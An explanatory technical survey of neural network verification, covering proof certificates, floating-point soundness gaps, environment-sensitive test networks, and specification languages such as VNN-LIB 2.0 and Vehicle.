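Testing a verifier can find bugs but can't show that none remain. Engineers could in principle prove the verifier's code correct, but Desmartin and colleagues consider this close to infeasible for a mature tool. The alternative is for the verifier to output a proof certificate, a record of the steps behind its verdict, which a much smaller program then checks. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, only this checker then needs to be verified.

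*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how Marabou does this. The method relies on the Farkas lemma, a classic result about linear inequalities. Take this pair:

2a + b ≤ 3

−4a − 2b ≤ −8

Doubling the first inequality and adding it to the second gives 0 ≤ −2, which is false, so no values of a and b satisfy both. According to the lemma, every contradiction between linear inequalities can be shown this way. If each inequality has the form "expression ≤ number", the list has no solution exactly when some nonnegative multipliers make the left sides cancel and the right sides add up to a negative number. The list can also include equations, whose multipliers can have either sign.

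The multipliers, here 2 and 1, are the certificate. A solver may take a long time to find them, but a checker only has to multiply and add.

A ReLU is not linear, but it becomes linear once a verifier splits it into its on and off cases. In the earlier example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and y = h₁ + h₂. To prove that y never exceeds 2.5, assume that some input makes y at least 2.5, which means −y ≤ −2.5. The branch-and-bound proof had three cases:

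1. **h₁ is off.** Add y − h₁ − h₂ = 0, h₁ ≤ 0, h₂ ≤ 2 and −y ≤ −2.5.
2. **Both are on.** Here y − 2x₁ = 0. Add this, twice x₁ ≤ 1, and −y ≤ −2.5.
3. **Only h₁ is on.** Here y − x₁ − x₂ = 0. Add this, x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and −y ≤ −2.5.

Each sum comes to 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible, so no case contains an input that breaks the claim. The certificate is a tree with two splits and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that each split concerns a ReLU in the network and covers both of its cases, then computes the sums. It doesn't have to choose splits or solve equations, the tasks that account for most of a verifier's complexity. If rounding has led Marabou to a false proof, the sum at the end of some branch will fail and the user will receive a warning.

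The original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so it could have had errors of its own. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. They then proved that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the constraints have no solution. Their proof first shows that valid multipliers rule out a solution at the end of a branch. It then shows that splitting into two cases never loses a solution, because any solution must satisfy one of them. Together, these two facts prove the result for trees of any size.

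### What certificates cost

Desmartin and colleagues tested their checker on 456 certificates from two sets of problems, on vehicle collisions and robot navigation. It accepted all of them, but exact arithmetic made it slow.

| Problems | ReLUs | Marabou finds the proof | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 137 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

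The times are averages for networks smaller than those of ACAS Xu, and the researchers left out certificates of 5 megabytes or more. They also switched off one of Marabou's main shortcuts for larger problems, which tightens bounds using the link between a ReLU's input and output. The Imandra checker can process such steps, but nobody has yet proved that part of the checker correct.

Certificates also slow down the verifier. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that they use a lot of memory and that some optimisations don't work with them. It proposes making proofs more compact by building them on a simplified version of the network.

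Deleting facts that the proof never uses also shrinks a certificate. When h₁ is off in the example, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 also holds, but the sum for that case doesn't use this fact. A long run accumulates many such facts. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, trace which facts each step depends on and remove the rest. Their best method made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, while adding 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time.

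These savings make certificates more practical, but the tree can still double in size with every unstable unit. Marabou also produces no certificates for curved activation functions, so this approach doesn't yet work for transformers.

### Proving the method correct

A certificate covers one run of a verifier. Researchers can also prove once and for all that a bounding rule is correct. A simple example is CROWN's upper line over an unstable ReLU, u(z − l)/(u − l), where l and u are the limits of z. If z is negative, the ReLU is 0 and the line is at least 0. If z is positive, the line exceeds z by

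(−l)(u − z)/(u − l),

which is never negative. The rule therefore holds for every unit and every range.

Proofs about a whole verification method are harder because they must hold for networks of every shape and size. Singh, Sarita and colleagues automate them in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025). A developer writes the bounding rules in a special-purpose language, and ProveSound checks them against a symbolic network representing all possible networks. This protects against mistakes in the mathematics, but the code implementing the rules can still contain bugs.

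Tobler, Syeda and Murray went further in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (CAV 2025) and proved an actual program correct. The program certifies that no change up to a given size can alter how the network classifies an input. It needs an upper limit on how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Earlier programs estimated this limit with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Suppose a layer stretches one direction threefold and leaves another unchanged. If power iteration starts exactly along the unchanged direction, it returns 1 instead of 3, and the program could certify an input that isn't robust. The researchers wrote their replacement in Dafny, a language that lets programmers prove that code meets its specification.

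*TorchLean* (2026) puts both the network and its verification in the proof assistant Lean. It uses the same definition of the network to run it and to reason about it, which avoids mismatches like the one over pooling windows. TorchLean also includes interval and CROWN-style bounds and an explicit model of 32-bit arithmetic. But engineers have to bring their networks into Lean, whereas with certificates they can keep using a fast, untrusted verifier.

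### What still has to be trusted

Few of the leading tools offer certificates. Marabou does, but it didn't enter the competition in 2025 or 2026. NeuralSAT's developers have published a method for generating and checking proofs. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT took the top three places in the 2026 competition, but their developers' descriptions for it don't mention certificates. The competition doesn't require certificates yet, though Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. Certificates would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, because users could rely on its proofs without trusting code that an AI agent wrote.

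An engineer who checks a certificate with the Imandra checker still has to trust Imandra itself and the program that turns the network file and the property into equations. The checker's correctness theorem also assumes that the starting ranges of the hidden units are correct, such as h₂ ≤ 2 in the first case of the example. If a bug made such a range too narrow, the checker could accept a proof of a false claim. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their proof towards the original specification, which would leave less to take on trust.

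For now, premise 2 is well supported for small ReLU networks whose proofs come with a checked certificate. For the larger networks in the competition, the evidence for it is the tools' track records, which don't show a false proof until someone finds a counterexample.

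## Whether the proof covers the network that actually runs

Premise 3 is that the verified network is the one that runs. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the verified network and the deployed one the implementation gap. Even an error-free verifier would usually leave this gap, because its proofs would be about a function on exact real numbers. The deployed program rounds almost every result and adds numbers in an order that depends on its hardware and software.

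### Why the order of additions matters

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point format, as a limited number of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. The 64-bit version, called double precision, keeps 53 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, but only every second one just above that. The number 2⁵³ + 1 falls exactly between two representable neighbours, and the usual rounding rule turns it into 2⁵³. As a result,

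(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

With real numbers, both sums equal 1. In the 32-bit format, which most machine learning software uses by default, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, about 17 million. A program that computes (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gets 0 in 32 bits and 1 in 64 bits, so the answer can depend on the format as well as the order of operations.

Trained networks rarely add numbers of such different sizes, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. But even a tiny error can make a proved property false. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, it always increases with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. A proof over the real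 numbers that SoftSign never decreases would therefore not hold for the 32-bit program.

A single unit in a network may add up thousands of products, and many things can change how a computer does this:

- Specialised chips often use 16-bit or 8-bit formats to save time and power.
- A graphics processor splits a long sum among many threads, and the order in which it combines the parts can vary. According to Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, two runs on the same processor can differ slightly, even after an engineer has fixed the choice of algorithms.
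- The batch size, meaning the number of inputs that the network processes together, can affect how a software library arranges the sums.
- Libraries choose between several algorithms for the same convolution, depending on the workload.
- Compilers and runtime software may fuse neighbouring layers into one step.
- Mathematical libraries approximate functions such as the exponential in different ways.
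- Engineers have to convert a network to ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this as a largely manual step that nobody verifies, and the resulting file doesn't specify the order of operations.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it proves holds for the network as a function on real numbers. It is practically sound if every property it proves holds for the network as it runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write out the difference for local robustness. Let f(x) be the list of margins by which the original class outscores each of the other classes. The usual verification problem is to prove that

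for every real input x within ε of x*, f(x) ≥ 0,

where x* is the original input and ε is the largest allowed change. The problem for the deployed network is to prove that

for every representable input x within ε of x*, and every z in r(x, E), z ≥ 0.

Here E is the deployment environment, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. The set r(x, E) contains every output the network could produce for x in that environment. If execution is deterministic, this set has only one member.

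Proving that a network satisfies a safety property in exact arithmetic does not prove that it does so when a computer runs it with rounding, and the converse also fails. The claim about the running network covers fewer inputs, because a computer can represent only some of the real numbers, but it may cover several outputs for each input. Rounding can also push a small positive margin below zero or raise a small negative one to zero. Rerunning the verifier in exact arithmetic gives a more reliable answer about the exact network but does not show whether the running network is safe.

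The sum from the previous section shows that the order of addition can determine whether interval bounds carry over to the deployed network. Suppose a verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. If it adds 2⁵³ and 1 first, it gets [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2], and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves [0, 2]. This interval contains both answers a computer might give, 0 and the exact answer, 1. If the verifier starts with 2⁵³ − 2⁵³, it never rounds and gets [1, 1]. The verifier is still theoretically sound because this interval contains the exact answer, but the interval misses the 0 that a computer would produce by adding 2⁵³ and 1 first.

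Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds always contain the exact result, and that they also contain the deployed network's output if the verifier uses the same order of operations, number format and rounding rules as that network. The second guarantee fails if the deployed network may use any order, because for some sums the verifier can pick an order whose interval misses a possible output.

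A verifier could look for the order of addition that gives the lowest result, since a lower bound for that order is safe for all the others. But simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find it, and the researchers suspect that the search is NP-hard. More precise methods don't avoid the problem, because on plain sums the linear bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic, and Szász and colleagues prove a similar result for zonotopes.

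### A network that changes with its environment

Szász and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by altering a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, so that it works normally in some environments and gets almost every image wrong in others. Of the five networks they made, two react to the number format and three to the order of operations. Accuracy was 98.11 per cent when a network behaved normally and 0.11 per cent when it didn't.

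The researchers ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, using two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. One of the networks had the following accuracy:

| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
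| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

An engineer who tested this network on a graphics processor in batches of ten would find no errors. If the same machine processed images one at a time, as a camera system might, nearly every answer would be wrong. The second order-sensitive network failed in only one of the eight environments, and the third failed in none, though it would fail under certain other orders.

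Szász and colleagues then tested ten verifier configurations on the networks, including several versions of CROWN with branch and bound. A configuration counted as detecting a network if it certified none of the first 100 test images. All ten detected the easiest order-sensitive network, and four detected the second, which the researchers attributed to luck. None detected the third, or the network that misbehaves when run in a number format other than the verifier's.

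The failures on the third network are less alarming than they sound, because avoiding them would have required the verifiers to consider orders of operations that none of the eight environments used. The number-format failures are harder to excuse, because nine of the ten configurations computed in 64 bits and certified a network that fails in 32 bits, the format most networks use.

### Do ordinary networks have this problem?

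Someone altered these networks on purpose. Evidence from unaltered networks mostly, but not completely, supports the objection that training is unlikely to produce such behaviour by accident.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested unaltered networks that they had trained to classify digits and small photographs robustly. They dimmed an image until the verifier, MIPVerify, could only just prove that small changes would not alter its class. They could then find a nearby image that the running network classified differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. Rounding errors differed enough among the five ways of computing convolutions they examined in PyTorch that each needed its own counterexamples. Rounding can therefore invalidate proofs about ordinary networks, but the researchers had to look for inputs at the edge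 of what the verifier could prove. MIPVerify also relies on an optimiser that rounds, so its own errors may have contributed.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified certifier that he had developed with Tobler and Syeda. The certifier's proof assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. For each of three ordinary 32-bit networks, he found certified inputs for which the guarantee failed when the network ran. These failures involved input changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, whereas the standard robustness tests for these networks allow changes of 0.141 to 0.3. At those standard sizes, he searched around every certified test image and found no counterexample.

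Murray then altered the weights of the same networks to enlarge their rounding errors. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The certifier still approved most of the test images it had approved before, but the search now found counterexamples to 24 certificates for the digit network, 204 for a network that classifies clothing and 370 for one that classifies small photographs. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

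Rounding errors in larger networks also seem to be smaller than the worst case allows. Yao and colleagues compared four models, including a language model with eight billion parameters, on four types of graphics processor. For transformers, the rounding errors of individual operations were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

Manino and colleagues translated small neural-network controllers from two competition benchmarks into C code and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had found for the real-number versions. For 206 of 208 violated properties, at least one counterexample also violated the property in the C code. The other two were probably false alarms for this particular code. False alarms are harmless, but these two show that borderline cases can arise without an attacker.

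For an unaltered 32-bit network, a proof with a wide margin will very probably still hold after rounding, but an engineer can't tell from the word "proved" how wide the margin was. High accuracy and a successful proof also don't rule out tampering with the weights, which matters to a utility company that buys a network from a supplier. Smaller number formats increase the risk from rounding. When Murray ran his three ordinary networks in 16 bits, the counterexamples were thousands of times further from the certified inputs than in 32 bits.

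### Fixing the order of operations

The most direct remedy is to make the deployed network deterministic and have the verifier follow its exact steps. Szász and colleagues think practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions of this kind, because covering every possible order of operations would take too much computation. Their result on interval bounds then provides the guarantee. None of the ten configurations they tested accounted for the deployed network's order of operations, so developers would have to add this.

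Engineers can already produce suitable code with an open-source tool from the software company emmtrix, which translates ONNX files into deterministic C code. Emmtrix's *New Milestone* (2026) reports that the tool passes about 98 per cent of the official ONNX tests, which is good evidence that it translates individual operations correctly. A proof would still have to use the same order of operations as the generated code, and the compiler would have to preserve that order.

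Determinism is hard to achieve in large networks. Yao and colleagues point out that it means giving up the chip makers' optimised libraries and redesigning many parallel sums by hand. It is easier for small controllers. An ACAS Xu network, for example, is small enough that an ordinary processor can run it one operation at a time in a fraction of a millisecond.

The verifier also has to round its limits in the safe direction at every step, which can slow it down considerably. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot gave PyRAT nine problems from the SAT ReLU benchmark, with safe rounding on an ordinary processor and five minutes per problem. PyRAT solved only one, and their own solver, JET, which rounds safely on graphics processors too, solved only two.

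### Using whole numbers instead

Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total fits in the available memory. Engineers can therefore avoid much of the problem by quantising a network, or replacing its floating-point numbers with integers, usually 8-bit ones. Jia and Rinard recommend this as an alternative to modelling floating-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as whole multiples of a fixed step, as another promising route to verification that is sound in practice.

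But a quantised network is a new function, and proofs about the original don't carry over to it. In Bollig's second example network, from the first section, the largest weight is 1.13, so a signed 8-bit number can hold all the weights in steps of 1/64. If an engineer stores the final constant in the same way, 0.07 becomes 4/64, or 0.0625. When both inputs are zero, the network then outputs 0.0625, which is below the proved lower limit of 0.07.

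The engineer has to verify the quantised network itself, and most leading verifiers can't do this directly because they are designed for real numbers. A ReLU has two straight pieces, whereas rounding to 8 bits produces a staircase with up to 256 steps. Cordeiro and colleagues list several methods designed for quantised networks, some using SMT solvers that work on individual bits and others using integer programming. Networks whose weights and activations take only two values can sometimes be expressed as pure logic problems, for which very fast solvers exist.

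### Adding an error bound to the proof

An engineer can also keep the real-number proof and bound how far rounding could move the result. Murray does this for Lipschitz certificates, which use a constant L that limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. If the predicted class leads another class by a margin m, and an input change of size ε can reduce that margin by at most L·ε, then the change cannot switch the prediction to that other class when m is greater than L·ε.

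A running network doesn't have such a constant, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. Murray therefore uses the constant of the real-number function and accounts for rounding separately:

m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

Here m is the margin that the running network computes for the original input, and E₁ limits how far m can be from the exact margin. L·ε limits how much the exact margin can change between the original input and any other allowed input, and E₂ limits the rounding error at that other input. If m is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, then L·ε is 1.5 and the real-number check passes by 0.5, so the prediction is safe if E₁ and E₂ add up to less than 0.5.

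Murray computes the limits layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives, and it adds some new rounding error:

new limit = (magnification × old limit) + fresh error

When a computer adds up n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about (1 + 2⁻²⁴)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 1,000 products, that factor is about 0.006 per cent. The limit holds for every order of addition, so the verifier doesn't have to know the order or search for the worst one. Murray also checks that no number can grow too large for the format. He proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but not the Python program that applies it.

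He tested the method on six networks. The table gives the share of test inputs that each network classified correctly and for which the certificate also held:

| Data | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST, clothing | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
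| EMNIST, 62 characters | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64 bits to measure the actual size of its values and rounding errors, which allowed tighter limits. Either way, each certificate took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The method rejected every false certificate he had found earlier, including those for the altered networks.

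Accounting for rounding only slightly reduced the share of inputs that could be certified, except on CIFAR-10. Network size can't be the cause, because one of the character networks has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but lost less than one percentage point. Rounding errors grow with the overall size of the input, and a photograph is very large compared with the change that the certificate has to cover. The number format matters even more. Accounting for rounding did not reduce the share certified in 64 bits, but in 16 bits the method could not certify any inputs.

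Murray's program handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and it proves only that small input changes don't change the classification. It couldn't prove a condition like Property 3 of ACAS Xu. The theory also assumes standard floating-point rules, so it doesn't yet cover fused operations or many specialised chips.

Other verifiers account for rounding at every operation instead of adding one limit at the end. Murray compared his method with GPUPoly, the graphics-processor version of DeepPoly, after adjusting GPUPoly in a way that slightly undercounts 32-bit rounding. GPUPoly's result fell from 97.1 to 96.7 per cent for MNIST, but from 41.3 to 3.0 per cent for CIFAR-10. Even this approach doesn't guarantee practical soundness in every environment, since the original DeepPoly was among the verifiers that failed the two hardest tests by Szász and colleagues.

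### Verifying the exact arithmetic

A verifier can, in principle, model every rounding step exactly. Jia and Rinard note that SMT solvers can do this, but that those built for neural networks use approximate arithmetic to save time. Another tool, FMIPVerify, bounds the rounding errors within a mixed-integer program. Murray points out that its developers tested it on images of only 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about ten times smaller than his.

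The most literal approach is to verify the network's source code. An engineer translates the ONNX file into C, adds the property as a condition the program must never violate, and runs a general-purpose software verifier. Because the C code specifies the number format and the order of operations, a proof covers the program itself, provided that the compiler preserves the code's behavior and the verifier models the math library accurately.

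Manino and colleagues tested how well this works with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 problems with known answers. The problems range from single activation functions to complete networks of up to 170,000 parameters. They gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes per problem. On average, the verifiers returned correct answers for 11 per cent of the problems, incorrect answers for 3 per cent, and no conclusion for the rest.

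CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but it also reported 121 violations that didn't exist. PeSCo gave ten false proofs. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. The tools did best on single layers, where they solved 42 per cent of the problems on average, and only CBMC, ESBMC and Pinaka solved more than half. No tool solved half of the problems on activation functions. On every group of complete networks, the average was below 10 per cent. One of these groups came from reinforcement learning and included a controller for docking a spacecraft. CBMC solved 80 of that group's 296 problems, and the other seven tools solved none.

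Some of the errors came from the math library. The C standard doesn't specify exactly how functions such as the exponential should round, so verifiers may have to rely on assumptions. Manino and colleagues supplied the code of one math library, which eliminated nearly all the wrong answers from CBMC and one other tool on problems that used these functions.

Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved only 114, with no errors. The best tools could check most single layers, but an engineer can't count on getting an answer for a complete network, even one much smaller than the image classifiers in the verification competition.

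### A safer version of ONNX

All of these remedies depend on knowing what the network file means, and ONNX is often vague about this. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence, with no mathematical definition. For some other operations, it refers readers to the software libraries. This leaves room for errors like the one described earlier, in which two verifiers moved a pooling window incorrectly.

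The SONNX working group is developing a safety profile of ONNX, a version for safety-critical systems. In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues called the effort embryonic. Jenn presented initial results in *SONNX*, a talk at the DATE 2026 conference, along with the limits of ordinary ONNX for certification. Critical Software, a company in the group, describes work on precise definitions of individual operations and whole networks, which would let computers check proofs about them. Two research events in 2026, SAIV and FLoC, accepted papers on this work.

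With precise definitions, the verifier and the code generator would use the same description of what a convolution or pooling layer computes. But if those definitions cover only real numbers, two correct implementations could still round differently. For the proof to cover the network that runs, the profile or the engineers who use it would also have to fix the number format and either prescribe an order of operations or set a limit on the rounding error.

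## Which safety properties can be stated formally

Premise 4 is that engineers can define the property they want and express it in the verifier's input language. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the properties that researchers verify into geometric properties, hyperproperties and domain-specific rules.

### Classes of properties

Geometric properties concern how close inputs are to one another, whatever the numbers mean. The best known is local robustness. For a fixed input x*, it requires that

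for every x, if ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ ≤ δ.

The double bars denote distance, ε limits the change in the input, and δ limits the change in the output. Because x* is fixed, the engineer can compute f(x*) beforehand, so the verifier has to analyze only one unknown run.

A hyperproperty compares two or more runs, none of them fixed in advance. Global robustness is the standard example:

for every x and x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ.

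Cordeiro and colleagues define hyperproperties slightly differently, as any properties that must hold for all inputs, not just those near the data. Monotonicity is another hyperproperty. If a network estimates a train's braking distance, the estimate should never fall when the speed rises and everything else stays the same. Bollig adds fairness, which requires that two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender get the same decision.

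For a classifier, global robustness is too strict. Somewhere between an input of one class and an input of another there is a boundary, and two inputs on either side of it can be as close as one likes. Confidence-based robustness avoids this problem by exempting inputs near a boundary:

for every x and x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and the network's confidence at x is at least κ, then x and x′ get the same class.

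Domain-specific rules depend on what the numbers mean. Property 3 of ACAS Xu is one. Another comes from Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, and concerns a network that keeps a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The network receives the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, both in metres from the centre of the road, and returns a change in sideways velocity. The rule is that

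for every x and y, if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

No class of formal properties includes a definition of "there is a runway in this picture". Researchers usually take a set of labelled pictures instead and require local robustness around each one. This requirement is precise, but it covers only those pictures and slight variations of them.

### What VNN-LIB 1.0 left out

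Most verifiers read properties in VNN-LIB, a language that borrows its notation from SMT solvers. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so the user has to negate the property first. To prove that output 0 always exceeds output 1, the user asks for an input that makes output 0 less than or equal to output 1. If the negation is wrong, the verifier may correctly prove a different property from the one the user intended.

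The first version of the VNN-LIB language assumed a single network with one input and one output. It could not refer to a second network, a second run of the same network, or a value inside a hidden layer. To compare two runs, researchers had to merge two copies of the network into one ONNX file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) objects to this because the verifier can't reuse bounds computed for one copy on the other, and because the file it verifies is not the one engineers deploy.

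VNN-LIB 1.0 also had no number types, so authors couldn't specify whether a property concerned real numbers or 32-bit ones. It lacked an official grammar, and developers ended up with incompatible variants. It didn't define what a query means mathematically, so no one could prove that a tool had translated a property correctly. The files were very long. Cordeiro and colleagues needed a couple of thousand lines to write the one-line robustness formula for a small image of a digit, because each pixel required its own limits.

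### VNN-LIB 2.0

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its theoretical foundations in May 2026. A query now declares its networks, each with named and typed inputs and outputs, and then lists conditions on them. A network can have several inputs, such as an image and a list of facts about it, and the query's writer can also name values in hidden layers.

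An author can link two declared networks with the keyword "equal-to" if both use the same model file, or "isomorphic-to" if they have the same structure but possibly different weights, for instance before and after retraining. Verifiers can then share bounds between the two networks.

Stating the braking-distance property requires two copies of the same network. In the query below, input 0 is the speed in metres per second and input 1 is the train's mass in tonnes. The query omits the opening line, which gives the language version.

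```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= U[0] 60.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 50.0) (<= X[1] 500.0)))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The verifier searches for a pair of trains of equal mass in which the second is at least as fast as the first, but the network predicts a longer braking distance for the first. If the verifier proves that no such pair exists, the network is monotone in speed over the stated range.

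The VNN-LIB standard now formally defines a query as satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all its conditions true at once. The definition was hard to write because the query refers to an ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must supply, including its number types and the function that each network computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its parts are consistent.

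This makes the meaning of VNN-LIB only as precise as that of ONNX. The definition also assigns one output to each input, so it doesn't describe a graphics processor whose sums vary from run to run.

### Permission to be unsound

Most verifiers treat networks as functions on real numbers, so they can't guarantee their answers to float32 queries. Roy and colleagues didn't want to exclude these verifiers, so they added a type called "real". A query that uses this type must use it throughout. The verifier may then ignore rounding, so its result may be false for the network as it actually runs.

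The correct answer to a query can depend on the choice of type. A monotonicity query about SoftSign, the activation function from the previous section, has a counterexample with float32 but not with the type "real". The new type doesn't close the implementation gap, but an auditor can now see from the query which claim the verifier had to prove.

### What the language still lacks

Every VNN-LIB query asks whether some set of inputs exists. By negating a property, an author can therefore state that something holds for every input, but can't combine "for every" with "there is". Suppose a network controls a valve, and an engineer wants to know that it can produce every flow rate:

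for every y between 0 and 1, there is an x such that f(x) = y.

The grammar has no way to write this alternation of quantifiers.

VNN-LIB's arithmetic is limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it has no division, exponential or cosine. ACAS Xu receives an intruder's distance and direction, so a rule about how far ahead the intruder is would need the distance times the cosine of the direction. Polynomial upper and lower bounds can sometimes replace such a function, with some loss of precision.

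The language also can't express probabilities, such as a claim that a network fails on at most one input in a million. It has no way to represent time directly. A specification can declare ten copies of a controller and connect each copy's inputs to the previous copy's outputs, which covers ten steps, but stating that something never happens would require infinitely many copies.

Another gap is that an author can't directly require a quantised 16-bit network's output to stay close to that of the 32-bit original, because both sides of a comparison must have the same number type. Declaring everything "real" would avoid this restriction but would let the verifier ignore the rounding that the author wants to check.

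Roy and colleagues have received proposals to add derivatives and a standard format for proof certificates. Verifiers don't have to support everything already in the language. A standard command lets each tool report which queries it accepts, so a tool that handles only single networks can reject the braking-distance query.

### Vehicle and CAISAR

VNN-LIB has no reusable definitions, so an image query needs separate limits for every pixel. Two higher-level languages let users write a property once, and a compiler generates the full query.

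CAISAR builds on WhyML, a language for program verification. A user can define robustness in a few lines, apply the definition to a whole file of images and send the result to any of the leading verifiers. Vehicle has a stricter type system. For example, it records the size of every array, so the compiler rejects a reference to a sixth input in an array of five before verification starts. From one specification, Vehicle can produce queries for the verifier Marabou, a training objective that penalises violations, and a statement for use in a proof assistant. It works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

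A more expressive language doesn't make more properties provable. The Vehicle language lets users write non-linear conditions and alternating quantifiers, but the Marabou verifier can't handle them, so the compiler returns an error that explains where the problem arose. These explanations are useful because some specifications are over 300 lines long.

### The embedding gap

Engineers describe a system in terms of speeds, distances and switches, but a network receives a list of numbers, usually rescaled to a small range. Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between these two representations the embedding gap.

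Some network inputs represent "yes" or "no", encoded as 1 or 0. Specifications commonly let such an input take any value from 0 to 1, so the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97, a value the real system never produces. A specification could instead require "x = 0 or x = 1", but twenty such inputs would have more than a million combinations.

Cordeiro and colleagues and Daggitt and colleagues describe the same route across the gap. Let e convert real quantities into the network's inputs, let u convert its outputs back, and let s be the program around the network. The proof then consists of three lemmas:

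1. **Network:** Ξ(f). The trained network f has the network property Ξ.
2. **Embedding:** for every g, if Ξ(g), then Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e). Any network with property Ξ, once connected to the conversions, has the solution property Φ, which concerns real quantities.
3. **Program:** for every h, if Φ(h), then Ψ(s(h)). Any component with property Φ makes the whole program satisfy the program property Ψ.

Together, the network, embedding and program lemmas prove Ψ for the program that contains f. A verifier can prove the network lemma, and a proof assistant is better suited to the program lemma because it can be used to reason about the surrounding software and physics. Neither is well suited to the embedding lemma, and Vehicle's developers designed it to handle that lemma.

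In the car example, Ψ is that the car never leaves a road 6 metres wide. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and each sensor reading is off by at most 0.25. Φ is the rule given earlier, that f(x, y) + 2x − y stays between −1.25 and 1.25. In the model that Daggitt and colleagues use, the car's next position works out as

(f(x, y) + 2x − y) − 2a + b + w,

where a is the error in the current reading, b is the error in the previous one and w is the change in the wind. The distance from the centre is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3, and the car is still on the road. Its next sensor reading will be within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the rule applies again, and the argument repeats for any number of steps. Daggitt and colleagues checked this proof in Agda.

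The network itself never receives metres. A conversion turns each reading r into (r + 4)/8, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. If p and q are the converted readings, Marabou has to show that no allowed inputs make

output + 16p − 8q ≥ 5.25 or output + 16p − 8q ≤ 2.75.

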